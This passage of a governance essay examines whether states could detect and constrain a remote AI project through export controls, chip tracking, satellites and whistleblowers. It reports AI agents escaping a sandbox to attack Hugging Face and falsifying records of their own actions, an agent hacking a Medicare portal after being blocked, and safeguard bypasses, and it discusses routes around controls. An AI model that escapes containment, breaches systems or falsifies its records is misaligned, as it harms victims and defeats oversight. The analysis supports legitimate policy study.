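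The clause has no legal force against a state, because two private parties cannot remove a government's powers by contract. It is half right about sovereignty, since Article II prevents any state from owning Mars. But a state's authority over its companies, citizens and registered spacecraft does not depend on owning the place where they are. An American company on Mars would still need American authorisation and supervision under Article VI, and the ship that took it there would remain under the jurisdiction of its state of registry.

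Over time the legal links would weaken. Article VIII gives a state jurisdiction over objects "launched into outer space". A data centre that settlers built from Martian metal and silicon would never have been launched, so it would have no state of registry. Citizenship would also become less common with each generation. A child born on Mars to American parents who had lived in the United States would normally be American. That child's own children might not be, because US law generally requires at least one parent to have lived in the country. After two generations, a settlement could consist largely of people and machines with no clear tie to any state on Earth.

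Enforcement would become difficult long before that. Ships can leave for Mars on an efficient route only about every 26 months and take roughly six months or more to arrive. A court order would reach the settlement within minutes, but officers to enforce it might arrive three years later. Threats against bank accounts on Earth would mean little to people who never intended to return. A government that wanted to use force would have to decide whether a computer on another planet was worth fighting a war at enormous distance.

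Distance protects Earth as well. A signal from Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, so a Martian AI could not trade on a stock exchange or control a drone in real time. But it could still send copies of itself, or instructions for building weapons, to anyone on Earth who was listening.

All of this assumes a settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth. In February 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, which he thought might take less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty. His forecasts have often been too optimistic. Until the settlers could make their own medicines, spare parts and chips, a government could force them to comply by refusing to license cargo flights.

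## What would a remote AI project still need from states?

A settlement on Mars would need cargo flights for many years, and a remote site on Earth would need tankers, supply ships and data links. Governments that could not lawfully board the founder's ship could still ban firms on land from serving it, as Britain did with the pirate radio stations. How well this worked would depend on what the site used, who sold it, and how much the founder had stored before a government acted.

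### What the site uses

In March 2025 xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate the founder's 100 megawatts would run about 67,000 chips, which would cost about $3.4 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives a target of 1.2 million newer chips for xAI's second site, Colossus 2. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, more than nine times the founder's supply.

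| Input | Who controls it | When a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | American designers, chiefly Nvidia; factories in Taiwan; memory makers in South Korea and the United States | At once if the chips have not arrived; over years if they have |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML in the Netherlands; other toolmakers in the United States and Japan | Only if the founder tries to make chips |
| Generators and transformers | A few large firms in the United States, Europe and Asia | Before opening, then whenever a major part breaks |
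| Fuel | Many oil-producing states and traders | Within weeks or months, depending on storage |
| Network links | States where cables land or that license satellite operators | At once for sales; much less for training |
| Launches, for a site in orbit | States that license rockets | Before opening, then for every replacement satellite |
| Spare parts | Mostly the makers of the chips and power equipment | Within months |
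| Staff | States where they hold citizenship or have family | At the next crew change |
| Banking | Governments that regulate the large banks, above all the United States | Within days |
| Insurance | Mostly insurers in Britain and the rest of Europe | At the next port call |
| Customers | States where the customers live or do business | When the founder's savings run out |

Fuel would run out first. Diesel generators that turn 45% of the fuel's energy into electricity would burn about 450 tonnes of it a day, so a tanker carrying 100,000 tonnes would last just over seven months. But states would find it hard to cut off the supply. Russia and Iran have kept selling oil under sanctions, partly through tankers with obscure owners and false flags, and a founder who paid above the market price could probably find a seller. At $800 a tonne, a year's supply would cost about $130 million. Ten square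 kilometres of solar panels could replace the diesel if the founder had an island to put them on and enough batteries for the night.

Chips fail often enough that staff would have to deal with faults every day. Meta reported in 2024 that a training run for its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and that faulty chips or their memory caused 220 of these stops. At that rate, the founder would have about 17 such faults a day. Over a year, they would affect 9% of the chips. Replacing every affected chip would cost about $300 million, but the actual cost would be lower because some would need only a restart.

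Governments could put pressure on the founder most quickly through banks. Most international payments in dollars pass through American banks, so US sanctions could stop the founder from buying diesel or paying wages by ordinary means. Insurance matters mainly for ships. Twelve mutual insurers cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and many ports turn away ships without such cover.

The United States has also restricted what its citizens may work on abroad. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some left their jobs when the rule came in. A similar rule for unlicensed AI sites would force the founder's American staff to choose between the project and being able to go home.

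### The argument for controlling chips

Many researchers think governments can best regulate AI through its hardware, an approach called compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Large clusters are detectable because they need big deliveries of chips and a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another. Officials can count chips and work out how much training they could do. Few firms can make the most advanced chips, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading ones, and ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest layers.

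A regulator can use such counting to apply a rule like the one in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in training. At that rate, the founder's 67,000 chips would do about 2.7 × 10^19 operations a second and pass the threshold in a little over four days.

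Sastry and colleagues also expected evasion. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) quotes their forecast that people without access to chips would first smuggle them, use uncontrolled types or rent computing from others, and later learn to work with larger numbers of weaker chips. All of this has happened in China, the main target of American chip controls.

### What American export rules cover

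The US government controls exports of advanced AI chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them, because the factory relies on American technology. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that, until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, or to any company, wherever it operated, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country. Chinese companies responded by renting chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

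The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, has now restricted this rental business. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from the restricted countries a large amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that the threshold equals about 750 H100 chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that linked sites count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work among them. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew the data centre was serving restricted companies. The rule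 also covers chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that an operator who starts serving restricted companies after buying the chips needs a new authorisation.

BIS now also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that files reports. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers.

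None of these rules is aimed at a person like the founder. The site would have about ninety times the threshold number of chips, but the threshold counts only computing supplied to companies from restricted countries. If the Delaware company kept its headquarters in the United States, had no Chinese customers and chose a host country outside the licensing list, it could probably ship the chips without a licence. It is less certain how BIS would treat a barge on the high seas, because the rules depend on destination countries and company headquarters. Launching the chips into orbit would not count as an export under the regulations, but taking them to a launch site in another country would.

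The broader AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have made things harder for the founder. It required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions, and controlled exports of some model weights. BIS never enforced it and formally cancelled it in the November rule.

The government could close this gap fairly quickly. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the licensing list, and BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to deal with it. BIS has also warned that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. A small state might decide that hosting one wealthy foreigner isn't worth that risk.

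The founder could not easily avoid export controls by designing a chip and paying a factory to make it. Under the November rule, chip factories need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless the designer is on BIS's approved list or qualifies as "authorized". Holland & Knight note that only designers from Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries can qualify as "authorized".

Part of the new rule may not survive a lawsuit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and that it lobbied for a new law, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to regulate these rentals. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited some of them since 2023. Congress may soon settle part of the matter. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs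 on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms. Congress had not yet passed the package.

### Tracking chips after the sale

An export licence controls a chip's first destination, so American officials also want to know where it is later. The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The version a House committee approved 42 to 0 in March did not require location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

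Ahead of the bill, Nvidia announced on 30 November that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can help American inspectors check which chips a customer has and where they are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, and that Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites but has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. An Nvidia spokesperson has put the number of its chips in approved countries in the tens of millions, so the software covers at most 1% of them.

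Software can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to a server whose position is known. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a quick reply proves the chip is near. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Checks that accurate could show that chips had moved from Singapore to the middle of the Pacific, but could not reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

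Nvidia's requirement would not apply to the founder anyway, because it covers foreign neoclouds, and the founder's company is American and does not rent out its chips. If a later law required tracking, the founder could disconnect the cluster. Nvidia would see that 67,000 chips had stopped reporting and could refuse to sell more or repair the old ones, but it could not tell where the chips were.

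### How many chips smugglers move

China's experience gives some idea of how many chips might reach the founder if governments forbade sales. Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware. Tom's Hardware converts this to between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips, but has to guess which models they were. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

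Nvidia disagrees, and a spokesperson says in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* that recent court cases show diversion of less than 0.5%. But court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have found, so they give a minimum. Epoch AI's range is so wide because it includes a guess about undetected smuggling. The two claims are also closer than they sound, since 660,000 chips would be only about 3% of 20 million.

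The founder would need about a tenth as many chips as Epoch AI's central estimate. One alleged scheme moved chips fast enough. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro, alleging that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, while replicas fooled the inspectors. At the founder's price of $50,000 per chip, that is roughly 10,000 chips in about three weeks. A scheme that kept up this pace would fill the site in about five months.

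Smuggling to a remote site would be harder in some ways than smuggling to China, which has thousands of possible buyers, busy ports, and a government with little reason to help American inspectors. The founder would be a single, well-known buyer whose deliveries all had to reach one place, so investigators who traced one shipment would find the others.

### Reaching a site through its operator

Richardson and colleagues wanted to measure how far governments could act through the companies that run data centres. In 2024 they used an AI search tool to look for national computing projects in 193 countries. They ran ordinary searches where the tool found nothing clear, and checked the entries by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, representing about $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

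American companies ran 48% of this by value, local companies 11% and Chinese companies 5%. Another 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States itself, so Richardson and colleagues estimate that American authorities have a legal claim over about 76% of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The same calculation gives 80% for AI data centres.

The calculation counts every project with no known operator as beyond American reach. If American companies ran about 75% of those projects by value, the same share as for projects with known operators, the share within American reach would be nearly nine-tenths. But the list probably misses many Chinese data centres, and including them would lower the figure. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building.

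American companies operated, owned, funded or supplied hardware to projects representing 93% of the AI investment in the study, and every AI project that named its chips used American designs. Even a founder with no outside operator would therefore have trouble avoiding American hardware. About 12% of the projects reported serious setbacks, most often because of local politics or regulation, or a shortage of money, energy, skilled people or chips. Most of these projects had a government's approval, which the founder would not have.

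### Customers as leverage

A government that cannot reach a company's machines can still set conditions for selling to its people. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) explains that the EU AI Act applies to providers outside the EU if they put an AI system on the EU market or if people in the EU use the system's output. Foreign providers of high-risk systems and of many general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

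Seven percent of revenue would be many billions of dollars for a company like Microsoft. For a founder with no revenue, the maximum fine would be €35 million, about 1% of the price of the chips, and European officials would have trouble collecting even that from a company with no assets in Europe. They could more easily act against European businesses that used the founder's model, which would matter a good deal to a founder who needed sales.

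A founder who only wanted to train a model could ignore the EU AI Act for years, because it generally does not cover research and development before a system reaches the market. If the founder spent $130 million a year on fuel, $300 million on replacement chips and $25 million on fifty staff, a $2 billion reserve would last more than four years without any customers. Governments could shorten this by freezing the reserve, so they would have more leverage through the founder's banks than through the founder's customers.

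### How long a cut-off project could last

Supply controls work best before the chips arrive. Afterwards, the owner of a working cluster does not need Nvidia's permission to use it. Old chips also stay valuable. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with five-year-old A100 chips have tripled in price. If 9% of the founder's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after a little over seven years. If the site ran on diesel generators and had one full tanker, a complete cut-off would stop it after about seven months. With its own wind or solar power, it might run for several years, until pumps, switches and power converters broke and the staff ran out of spares. The staff might give up before the equipment failed, since few of the fifty would agree to stay for years without going home.

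The remaining chips could also do more each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14 months). OpenAI had earlier found that the computing needed for image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The table shows how long the founder would have to wait before 67,000 chips could train a model that now requires ten times as many.

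| Estimate | Computing needed halves every | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fastest | 5 months | 1.4 years |
| Epoch AI, central | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI, slowest | 14 months | 3.9 years |
| OpenAI, image recognition | 16 months | 4.4 years |

Even the slowest of these rates would more than make up for losing 9% of the chips each year. Despite export controls, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that it claimed rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. But some later research suggests that the largest gains come only at very large scale, so a small cluster might improve more slowly. The founder would also need to learn the new methods, from published papers or from the site's own research, and rivals would have the same methods and newer chips. A project cut off in 2026 could therefore keep becoming more dangerous for several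 years while falling further behind the leaders. Falling behind would end a bid for a decisive strategic advantage, but the founder could still use the model for a cyberattack or to design a weapon.

The cost of running a finished model has fallen even faster. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. A founder who had downloaded a large open model could run a copy on a few dozen chips. These would need around 50 kilowatts, which is less than the average output of a football pitch covered in solar panels. The other 67,000 chips would provide spare parts for well over a decade, so cutting off supplies would hardly affect the project. Removing the model's safeguards would also be easy. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples and less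 than $0.20 of computing.

The dependence would end permanently only if the founder could make everything the site uses. Chips would be the hardest to make. One of ASML's most advanced machines costs roughly $200 million or more and contains about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. A leading chip factory costs about $20 billion, several times the founder's whole budget. China has spent far more than that trying to build its own chip industry. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype of an ASML-type machine, but it had not yet produced working chips. Even a country that already owns such machines needs help maintaining them, which is why the Match Act, the remaining bill in the defence package, would require toolmakers to get American permission before servicing restricted equipment in China.

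Advanced AI might shorten the work by designing simpler machines, directing robots and finding substitutes for scarce materials, but it could not skip the physical steps. A wafer of advanced chips typically takes about three months to make even in a working factory, so each round of trial and error in a new one would be slow. The founder could settle for older types of chip, which can be made with simpler machines but use much more power for the same computing. Even a factory for those chips would require thousands of tonnes of imported equipment, and the founder would have to finish it before the original chips wore out. Once the factory was running, governments would lose their control over the founder's supplies. A government could prevent this by stopping the first shipments of machine tools, and the cluster would then shrink because the founder could not replace chips as they failed.

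## Could governments find a remote project, and would they confront it?

To stop a remote project, for example by blocking a shipment of machine tools, a government must notice the project, understand what it could do, decide to act and enforce the decision. State capacity is the practical ability to do all four. If the government fails at any step, it does not stop the founder. If a government had an 80% chance of completing each step, given that it had completed the earlier ones, it would complete all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

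A strong navy helps a government only after it has found a remote project and decided to seize it. Britain could have retaken Sealand at almost any time since 1967, but officials saw no reason to.

### What exposes a large site

The founder in the example announced the move, so nobody has to search for the site. A founder who said nothing would still leave traces, starting with the purchase of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips with no known owner. The founder's 67,000 chips would be about a fifteenth of those, so ownership records alone cannot rule out a hidden site of that size. These records also don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI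 had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think governments should track chips from the factory rather than search for data centres, because fewer than twenty factories make the relevant chips and most data centres do little AI work. They were planning for a state that cheats on a treaty, and they expect private developers to be less capable than states, more law-abiding and more likely to have whistleblowers.

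Power use and heat reveal a large site more directly. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so the founder's 100 megawatts could warm two and a half tonnes of sea water by 10°C every second. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the features that distinguish AI data centres in satellite images. Images from different dates show when builders cleared the land, put on the roofs and finished work. Data centres open in stages over months or years, so an analyst may spot one before it is fully running. Commercial lists of data centres vary in accuracy, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends checking them independently against satellite images.

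Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts and that detection becomes much harder below that. They rely on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. The founder's 100-megawatt site is ten times that size and would have few neighbours. Near a big city, an analyst has to tell a data centre from factories and warehouses, but there is little other reason to generate that much power on a small island with no industry.

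The 10-megawatt figure should be treated with caution because it depends on one analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the founder's, though they think one at the top of the range would be difficult to hide. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites will be too obscure for it to find, and that there are many sites below 100 megawatts. Intelligence agencies, however, may have methods that they don't publish.

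Ships are harder to track because they move. Radar satellites can detect them at night and through cloud, including ships that do not broadcast their position. Paolo and colleagues, in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), compared radar images with those broadcasts and found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking. A navy could probably find the founder's ship if it tried, but without a reason to look, it might take the ship for just another untracked vessel.

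If the founder sold the model's services, cable companies and satellite operators would see large amounts of data going to and from the site, even if they could not read it. A cluster that was only training a model would send much less, so its network traffic would be less likely to expose it.

The remaining source of information is the builders, suppliers and fifty staff the founder needs, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using records from the firms that supply data centres, since these sites need many specialised parts besides chips. Whistleblowers matter most for detecting the research itself, which leaves little physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It also proposes sting operations to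 catch researchers willing to join a covert project and chip owners willing to supply one.

### How soon officials would have to know

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what size of site governments could find, but not how long finding one would take. One way to think about the time is to suppose that each of the fifty staff has a 1% chance of informing a government in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has done so after six months is then 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the monthly chance is only 0.1%, it falls to 26%. Nobody knows which figure is closer. The staff would not act independently, because they would have the same pay, beliefs and fears, and many might not know what the model could do. But the calculation shows that the chance of a report depends heavily on how willing each person is to make one, and therefore on whether staff have a safe way to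 do so.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) defines an early warning as one that comes before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. If a site could pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold after four days of training, officials would in practice have to find it while the founder was still buying chips and building to meet that standard.

Governments have missed deadlines like this before. In 2008 US officials said that Syria had begun building a nuclear reactor in its eastern desert around 2001. They had found the building in satellite images by 2006, but became confident about its purpose only in 2007, when they obtained photographs from inside. Syria's security services could protect the site much better than the founder's fifty staff could protect theirs. But a reactor takes years to build, and the founder might need only months to train a model.

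### Knowing what the site is for

Officials who located the founder's site could calculate the most computing it might have done. Its 67,000 chips could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days, twenty-one times the EU threshold. They would find it much harder to estimate how capable the resulting model would be. If training methods improved at the rates Epoch AI estimated, the same chips could do the work of 3 to 28 times as many after two years. Satellite images would not show which methods the staff were using, or whether they were training a model at all.

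Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that leading AI laboratories understand the technology better than their regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch governments unprepared. He contrasts the $3.3 billion Washington spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, Kim (2026) attributes the gap in governance to who built the technology. The US Defense Department and publicly funded universities designed the foundations of the internet, while private companies built today's large AI models. Kim adds that even these companies do not fully understand their systems, and argues that governments struggle because nobody knows what AI is turning into. But Kim's example of genetically modified crops suggests that governments can manage without knowing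 how a technology will develop. In the 1990s, they decided which crops could enter the food supply and who had to show that a crop was safe. Rules like these take effect when a product reaches the public, but the founder of a remote project may never release one.

Outsiders can struggle to understand a project even when its owner lets them in, and the founder of a remote project would be under no pressure to invite anybody. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had falsified records of their own actions,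 but they did not determine when OpenAI first knew. Senator Josh Hawley, who has opened an investigation, complained that the researchers could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity.

Investigators can more easily examine a product they can use. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. In less than 12 hours per platform, its staff bypassed the safeguards and got information that could help someone carry out an attack. The office released its findings on 18 November, about half a year later. Investigators could not run this kind of test on a model with no outside users.

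### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long a government took to learn what an AI developer's system had done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then tried a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some requests, the agent hacked it and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

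| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
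| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Australia announces it publicly | 97 |

OpenAI discovered its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal only because it was reviewing billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then waited about four weeks before writing to an address meant for tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

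Once officials had the email, they took five days to confirm the weakness and nine to tell the prime minister's office. The other 83 days of the delay passed before OpenAI told anyone in government. A similar delay would cover most of a three-month training run, and the founder of a remote project might never send an email.

This was a small breach of an old system, so it may exaggerate how long a government would take to notice serious harm. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Officials would notice the same day if an attack shut down hospitals, but they might still not know which developer was responsible.

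### Governments that need the firms they oversee

A government that has noticed and understood a project may hesitate to confront the developer because it depends on that developer for something else. Segal calls the leading laboratories "indispensable partners for states". The best-known example of such dependence involves a satellite network, not AI.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter for help, and within hours Musk replied that Starlink was working there. Ukrainian units came to rely on it for communications and flying drones. That September, Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet, because he thought doing so would make SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. A businessman had therefore decided whether an army could carry out an operation. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had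 also ordered staff to cut coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian advance, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

The US government could have threatened SpaceX's launch licences or government contracts. Instead, the Pentagon signed a contract in June 2023 to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, so that the service no longer depended entirely on Musk's goodwill. Musk had influence because soldiers had no good substitute for Starlink, not because its satellites were in orbit. A remote AI developer could gain the same kind of influence only by first becoming a supplier.

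The Pentagon was much more aggressive towards Anthropic, although it depended on that company too. In negotiations over a contract worth up to $200 million, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains that the government had historically kept this label for foreign adversaries, and that the designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company.

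Yet the Pentagon could not easily do without Claude. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran a month after the order. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Rita Lin thought the claim that Anthropic was a danger contradicted the Pentagon's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act, because that threat treated the company as essential. She also noted that officials were still discussing the use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

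Lin blocked the designation provisionally in March and permanently on 27 August, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But the Pentagon had also relied on a different rule, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld its action under that rule by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier's good intentions do not matter if it can restrict what its product does, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' defence work, but civilian agencies could still use it.

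So the government confronted a developer despite depending on it, but that dependence made the confrontation inconsistent. Segal cites the dispute as evidence that the United States has no stable balance of power between AI firms and the state. He thinks China does, because the Communist Party sets the strategy and directs companies towards it.

The administration has been gentler about safety. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. This suggests that American officials are quicker to punish a company that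 defies them, as a founder who publicly rejected American authority would, than one that loses control of its systems.

### What governments can compel

Other officials have begun to use their legal powers. At the end of September a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to compel a company that refuses. Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer his questions about the Hugging Face attack. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is about to lead the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised early hearings on AI risks and wants Congress to pass a safety law. Australia's government also plans AI safety legislation in 2027.

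Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. By examining the model, officials could answer the questions that satellite images leave open. But a founder who sold nothing in Europe could largely ignore these powers and the rest of the Act.

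A government that wants to force a remote founder to comply usually has to find someone it can arrest. In August 2024, French police detained Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, when his private jet landed near Paris. Telegram was based in Dubai and had a reputation for ignoring requests for information, but Durov was a French citizen. Although France had not seized any of its servers, Telegram announced a month later that it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. The same method would work against a founder at a remote site only if they travelled, for example to reach a hospital or a bank, or to visit home.

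### Companies with armies

States have let private companies hold military power before and eventually taken it back. Elizabeth I granted the English East India Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and Charles II's charter of 1661 let it build forts and make war on non-Christian rulers. The Crown got trade and customs revenue without paying for distant wars. The Dutch East India Company had similar powers from 1602.

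The English East India Company came to rule Bengal after its victory at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes there. William Dalrymple, in *The Anarchy* (2019), puts its army at around 200,000 men in 1803, twice the size of Britain's. For a time the British government had reasons to leave the company alone. The company agreed in 1767 to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares.

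Parliament got its chance to regulate the East India Company in 1772, when the company ran out of money and asked for help. In return for a loan of £1.4 million, the company had to accept the Regulating Act of 1773, which gave ministers access to its correspondence on Indian revenue and military affairs. An act of 1784 put its political and military decisions under a government board. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on most Indian trade in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether in 1833. After the rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territory and army. Thousands of the company's European soldiers protested at the transfer, and the government let them go home.

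This took 85 years, but Britain never had to fight the company. Although the company's army was far away, the people who controlled it wanted things only Britain could give. The company's directors and shareholders lived in England, it needed Parliament to renew its charter about every twenty years, and its officers hoped to retire to England with their fortunes.

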